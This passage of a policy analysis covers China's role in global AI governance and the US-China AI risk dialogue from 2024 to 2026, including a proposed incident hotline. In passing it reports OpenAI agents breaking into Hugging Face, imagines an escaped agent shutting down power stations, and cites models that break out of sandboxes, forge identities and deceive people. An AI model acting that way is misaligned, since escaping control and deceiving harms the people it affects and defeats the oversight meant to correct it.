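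Some of the language comes from TC260's framework of two months earlier, which also paired preventing loss of control with limits on the same four weapons-related fields. A Chinese domestic text has therefore shaped one that carries the names of foreign professors. The emergency mechanism reappearing in a resolution sponsored by China would be much stronger evidence of influence.

The framework gives equal attention to fairness. It cites a UN finding that 118 of 193 member states had taken part in none of seven recent AI governance initiatives, while only seven countries had joined all of them. It also reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It proposes special development funds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building AI capacity.

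These aims can conflict. International control over computing power would make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but the authors also want algorithms, data and computing power to flow to countries that are behind. A workable rule would have to distinguish a university cluster in Nairobi from a data centre that could train a frontier model. The two differ enormously in size, so this is possible, but countries near the limit would argue about where to set it.

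### Consequences for rules on extreme risk

Since 2023, China's proposals have repeatedly called for a central role for the UN, opposed exclusive clubs, and asserted a right to develop AI alongside the duty to make it safe. *Qiushi*'s November essay combined the same positions, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) links the new organisation to a white paper on "more just and equitable" global governance.

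António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supports much of this. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him in Shanghai calling the new body a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. He said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. This argument is especially strong for extreme risk, since an AI that escaped human control would endanger people in countries that had no part in building it. Developers also could not avoid a rule by moving to another country if every country accepted it.

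But the UN is slow, and the World Internet Conference's own experts point out that negotiations take years while AI changes within months or even weeks. The United States also rejects the idea that the UN should direct AI governance. As long as it does, nothing adopted at the UN is likely to restrict Chinese laboratories, so China can champion the UN while giving up little. If an American government ever agreed to negotiate binding limits there, China's response would be much better evidence of its priorities.

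In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China prefers forums where only states negotiate to those that also admit companies and civil society. He expects China to use the World AI Cooperation Organization to make state control of information seem normal, and the organisation's members to promote this approach elsewhere. Forums limited to states would have one advantage in dealing with extreme risk, because only states can force a company to stop. But outside researchers have found many of the problems with frontier models, and officials meeting behind closed doors might never hear from them.

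China's objection to exclusive clubs could slow agreement on limits to superintelligence. Very few countries have laboratories that could build it, so a small group could agree sooner than 193 states. China's bilateral talks with Washington suggest that it mainly opposes small groups that leave it out. The new organisation is open to any state, which is consistent with China's position, but it can't settle much about frontier development while only one leading AI power takes part.

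For most countries, the right to develop needn't weaken rules to prevent catastrophe. Kenya or Laos could accept a ban on training superintelligence without giving up anything they were likely to do soon. The conflict is greater for China, which presents itself as a developing country and is close enough to the frontier that a limit would constrain its work. Its negotiators could call a freeze on AI capabilities at today's level a violation of equal rights. Beijing could more easily accept a limit that applied only above the current frontier, but that would allow more dangerous models in the meantime.

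Some observers expect China to influence safety more through its products than through diplomatic texts. In the same CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová writes that the new organisation mostly brings together what China already does with individual countries. Xi has promised training for officials, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Blablová thinks Chinese standards may spread as countries adopt Chinese infrastructure and models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China is trying to make open-weight models the global default, although she doubts that companies can earn much from them.

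The effect on long-term risk depends heavily on the safeguards that come with those models. Blablová also notes that some leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards. The treaty encourages open-source development, and wider use would spread these weaknesses along with the benefits. But the Action Plan also proposed safety guidelines for open-source communities. If the new organisation required models to be tested for dangerous abilities before it distributed them, it could improve safety in dozens of countries without waiting for Washington or the UN.

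## Talks between China and the United States

In talks with a rival, a government chooses whom to send, what to ask for and what to accept, and these choices can reveal more than its speeches. Chinese and American officials have held at least two formal sessions on AI risk, in May 2024 and September 2026, and their presidents have discussed it at summits. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with outside experts, and in Track 2 talks nobody represents a government.

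| Meeting | Who led | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chinese Foreign Ministry; US National Security Council and State Department | Little progress |
| Lima, November 2024 | Xi and Biden | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi and Trump | Agreement to open a government dialogue |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then Xi and Trump | First session of the dialogue; agreement to set up an incident channel |
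| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi and Trump | Humans should be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The Biden administration had to push for the first session. A speaker on ChinaTalk who took part in that effort recalled that Beijing's initial response was "essentially a cold shoulder", because it was unhappy with American export controls and the growing competition over AI. Chinese officials agreed to talk when they realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk. If that account is right, China's attendance is weak evidence of how worried its leaders were.

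The foreign ministers settled the arrangements in April 2024, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports that diplomats and security officials led both sides, so the difference was probably in the supporting staff and their instructions. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes.

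China could have sent scientists to Geneva, since a vice minister of science had taken a group of academics to the Bletchley summit six months earlier. The choice of delegates suggests that in early 2024 the Chinese government saw AI talks with Washington mainly as a place to complain about export controls on chips. Chinese officials may still have taken the risks of AI seriously but thought the controls were more urgent to raise with the country that imposed them.

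In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* attributes this understanding to the Geneva session. Neither country had to change much, because the United States had already adopted the same rule for its own forces in 2022 and no nuclear power is known to want a machine to decide on a launch.

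The understanding also omits most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. An AI system might wrongly report incoming missiles, or recommend a strike to a president who has only minutes to check its reasoning. A human would still make the decision in both cases. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed "red lines" and ways to assess the risks, and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

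### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China was more willing than the United States to publicise such talks. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the visit that the countries should "check brakes before setting off". Afterwards the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the United States had issued no similar statement in the week after the summit.

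Bessent described the plan in interviews more specifically than the Chinese did. He said the two sides would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the countries should ensure that AI serves "the progress of human civilization", a purpose so broad that the dialogue could cover almost anything.

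Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later. They were still only planned in July, when Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed up partner countries at the Shanghai conference in July. But the two presidents had agreed on the dialogue two months before the conference, which counts against this explanation.

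He Lifeng and Bessent finally discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during their regular trade negotiations. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in the headline but has only one sentence about it, at the end.

### What the two governments said they had agreed

Late on 25 September, the White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

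China's Commerce Ministry published its account on 28 September, in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* ("A Commerce Ministry official explains the results of the eighth round of trade talks"). This account also mentions risks and benefits, another session before the end of November, and a channel for incidents. The two accounts match so closely that the negotiators probably agreed on the wording.

The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change Trump wanted because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials have kept using the ordinary word for AI. The American term is misleading because the dialogue covers AI in general,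 and nobody has announced negotiations over whether to build machines far more capable than people.

The Commerce Ministry also said that He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade consultations. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry had been responsible for the Chinese side. The new arrangement makes AI safety part of negotiations that both presidents care about and that have been held regularly, with eight rounds since 2025. But neither He Lifeng nor Bessent regulates AI, and the same officials negotiate over tariffs and coal, so either side could easily hold up the AI talks to gain something elsewhere. Sun had recommended in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere, but that is harder to do when AI is part of the trade talks.

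### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

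Bessent hoped for a shared understanding of the main risks, whether from runaway agents or non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). He cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but mostly to argue that OpenAI's management was to blame and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

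The Hugging Face case shows why the definition of an incident matters. The agents and their victim both belonged to American companies, so the United States would have had nothing to report if an incident means harm that reaches the other country. If it means any escape by a frontier model, the United States would have had to tell China that a leading American laboratory had lost control of its agents. The second definition would give much earlier warning of the most important long-term dangers, but governments will like it less because they would have to admit failures that the other side might never have discovered.

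The Chinese side appears to want something fairly broad. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the state. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("The Washington meeting outlines a new way for China and the US to coexist on AI"), Li proposes red lines for dangerous behaviour and a system for warning of risks and reporting safety incidents. Li mentions models that break out of sandboxes, forge identities and deceive people. However, Li isn't a negotiator and gives no threshold.

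### Whether a hotline would work

Thorbecke points out that such lines haven't always worked. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on one, but Beijing declined the call.

An AI accident could be different because the country responsible may want to explain itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and began shutting down American power stations, Beijing would have a strong reason to call Washington at once and say it had not ordered the shutdowns.

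Washington might not believe the caller, though, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The caller would need to offer evidence, such as logs from the agent or a way to block it. Officials would have to agree on what to send before any crisis, and they could use a dialogue to do so. The balloon is also a worrying precedent for cases where the accused country is embarrassed or partly to blame, which will probably be most cases.

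Thorbecke also objects that a hotline only helps after something has gone wrong. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, because they understand the technology better than regulators do. This might catch problems earlier, but an official channel at least connects people who have permission to speak. Chinese companies aren't entirely free to share information, as Z.ai's withdrawn list of software flaws suggests.

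### Shenzhen and the military agreement

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next stage to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

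Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the presidents still met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control.

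The following day Bessent was more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI or, as he then put it, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The first rule would cover a drone that chooses a single target, while the second would allow it if a person had approved the wider operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two countries used about nuclear weapons in 2024. Xi's remark, as Global Times reports it, is about AI in general and could fit either rule. Until the governments publish a text, the agreement is best regarded as an extension of the nuclear understanding in spirit, and its practical content is unknown.

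It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's second session in Shenzhen, as Bessent had planned. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

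### Chips for safety

China's interest in export controls has led to the idea of a trade in which the United States would sell China better chips and China would accept stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject this in 2026 as it did in 2024. One good reason is that the United States couldn't take back the chips it had delivered if China quietly broke its safety promises, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether China is keeping them. The chips would also help Chinese companies build more dangerous models sooner.

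In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls will change its calculations. The Geneva talks support his first claim. The second is more doubtful, because the controls were one reason China was reluctant to talk. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article claiming that the United States has confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. More pressure in the name of safety would make that claim more convincing to Chinese readers.

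China may not concede much for the chips on offer, though supporters of a trade can argue that the United States has little else China wants from these talks. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, to Chinese customers. CSIS found that by May no H200s had reportedly reached China, because the Party had restricted purchases. In November Bessent again spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to make its own chips. If China turns down H200s when it could buy them, it is unlikely to give up anything on safety to get them.

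Beijing might feel differently about Nvidia's most advanced chips, and its protests against the November rules show that it still wants access to computing power abroad. The Trump administration isn't offering those chips, so for now the dispute is mostly theoretical. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the leaders didn't discuss chip controls in May. Leaving the subject out may have been necessary to start the dialogue.

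### Whether talks leak technology

Some Americans also worry that discussing safety would teach China how to build better models. The risk depends on the subject. Singer would let the two sides compare how they organise red-teaming, but not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialised knowledge in fields like biology that could help someone make a weapon. He also wants American developers to advise the government on what would give away trade secrets, though the developers have interests of their own.

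Much of what would remain is already public. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results resembled his company's. Chinese experts would probably learn little from an exchange about methods at this level that they couldn't already read, but officials could learn which results the other government takes seriously.

The Chinese have the opposite worry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation, but warns that China won't accept "being folded passively" into assessment and review systems defined by the United States alone. She also fears that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. So each side suspects that safety talks would let the other set the terms of competition. The obvious answer is to have both governments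 disclose the same kind of information, so that neither can easily use the talks to inspect the other.

### Where the two sides already think alike

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for subjects the two countries could discuss productively. It compares more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages to see which risks each side names and how it proposes to govern them. The paper finds strong or moderate overlap on making algorithms transparent and systems reliable, consulting a wide range of people, and using AI to improve safety.

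Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison is more systematic than a collection of alarming quotations because they classified whole documents and could record where the two sides differed. However, the subjects on which the two sides agreed are fairly easy. Any government wants reliable machines, and talks about reliability could continue for years without addressing what should happen if a laboratory is about to build something it can't control. The method also can't show what either government would concede, since people write policy documents largely for readers in their own country.

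Still, the easy subjects could lead to harder ones. Some of the technical work needed to test whether a medical chatbot reliably does what its designers intended is also needed to test a superintelligence, where human survival would be at stake. Xiao, who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, recommends a similar approach, with exchanges about testing, joint exercises based on imagined crises, and discussions of terminology.

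Xiao and Sun both work at the Tsinghua centre whose founding chair is Fu Ying. The centre has held Track 2 talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In these talks, unofficial participants can explore ideas that would commit a government if an official raised them. The scientists' dialogues that produced the 2024 red lines explored such ideas about extreme risks.

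It is harder to show that any of these meetings changed policy. On 12 May 2026, Xiao's list of suitable subjects included "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and four months later the governments agreed to set one up. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called in January for the official dialogue to resume, and it did. But hotlines are a standard idea from the Cold War, and Bessent pushed for the channel himself in September. Unofficial talks probably helped by familiarizing people on both sides with such proposals before their governments became interested. The talks also rely heavily on a few experts, so Americans who attend may overestimate how many Chinese officials share those experts' views.

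### Whose terms the talks follow

According to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, a reporter at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September said that China had favoured broad, multilateral rules covering ethics, procedures and human control, whereas the Americans wanted something limited to safety and early warning between particular parties. The reporter added that the new mechanism seemed to follow American thinking. Guo didn't dispute this. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and said that China was also willing to communicate with the United States through the dialogue.

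After three years of opposing exclusive clubs, China joined a two-member dialogue with the United States. It accepted a narrow incident channel without any public American promise on chips, which it had wanted in Geneva. In return, it got the word "benefits" in the dialogue's purpose and recognition as one of what Bessent calls the "two AI superpowers". China's acceptance suggests that its leaders now see some value in talking about AI risk for its own sake, or at least that they value equal status with Washington more than getting their way on the agenda.

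This record shows that China can hold up a bilateral agreement, as it did in 2023, but there is little sign that China is writing the rules. Xi has used the language about human control since 2023, but the American rule on nuclear weapons is older, so it would be wrong to treat Bessent's version of it as a Chinese success.

American policy also limits what anyone can learn from the talks. China has so far agreed to exchange views, to report incidents that nobody has defined, and to keep humans involved in decisions that it probably wanted humans to make anyway. No American government is known to have asked China to accept inspectors or to stop training models above a certain level. Washington can hardly ask for such limits while refusing to accept them itself. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and Bessent called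 that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Li describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries speed up despite growing calls to slow down, because neither will stop alone. This makes it easy for China to sound responsible, since it can endorse red lines in general with little risk that the United States will propose one that hurts Chinese companies. If Washington did propose one, and applied it to its own laboratories too, Chinese negotiators would have to accept it, refuse it or say what they wanted in return.
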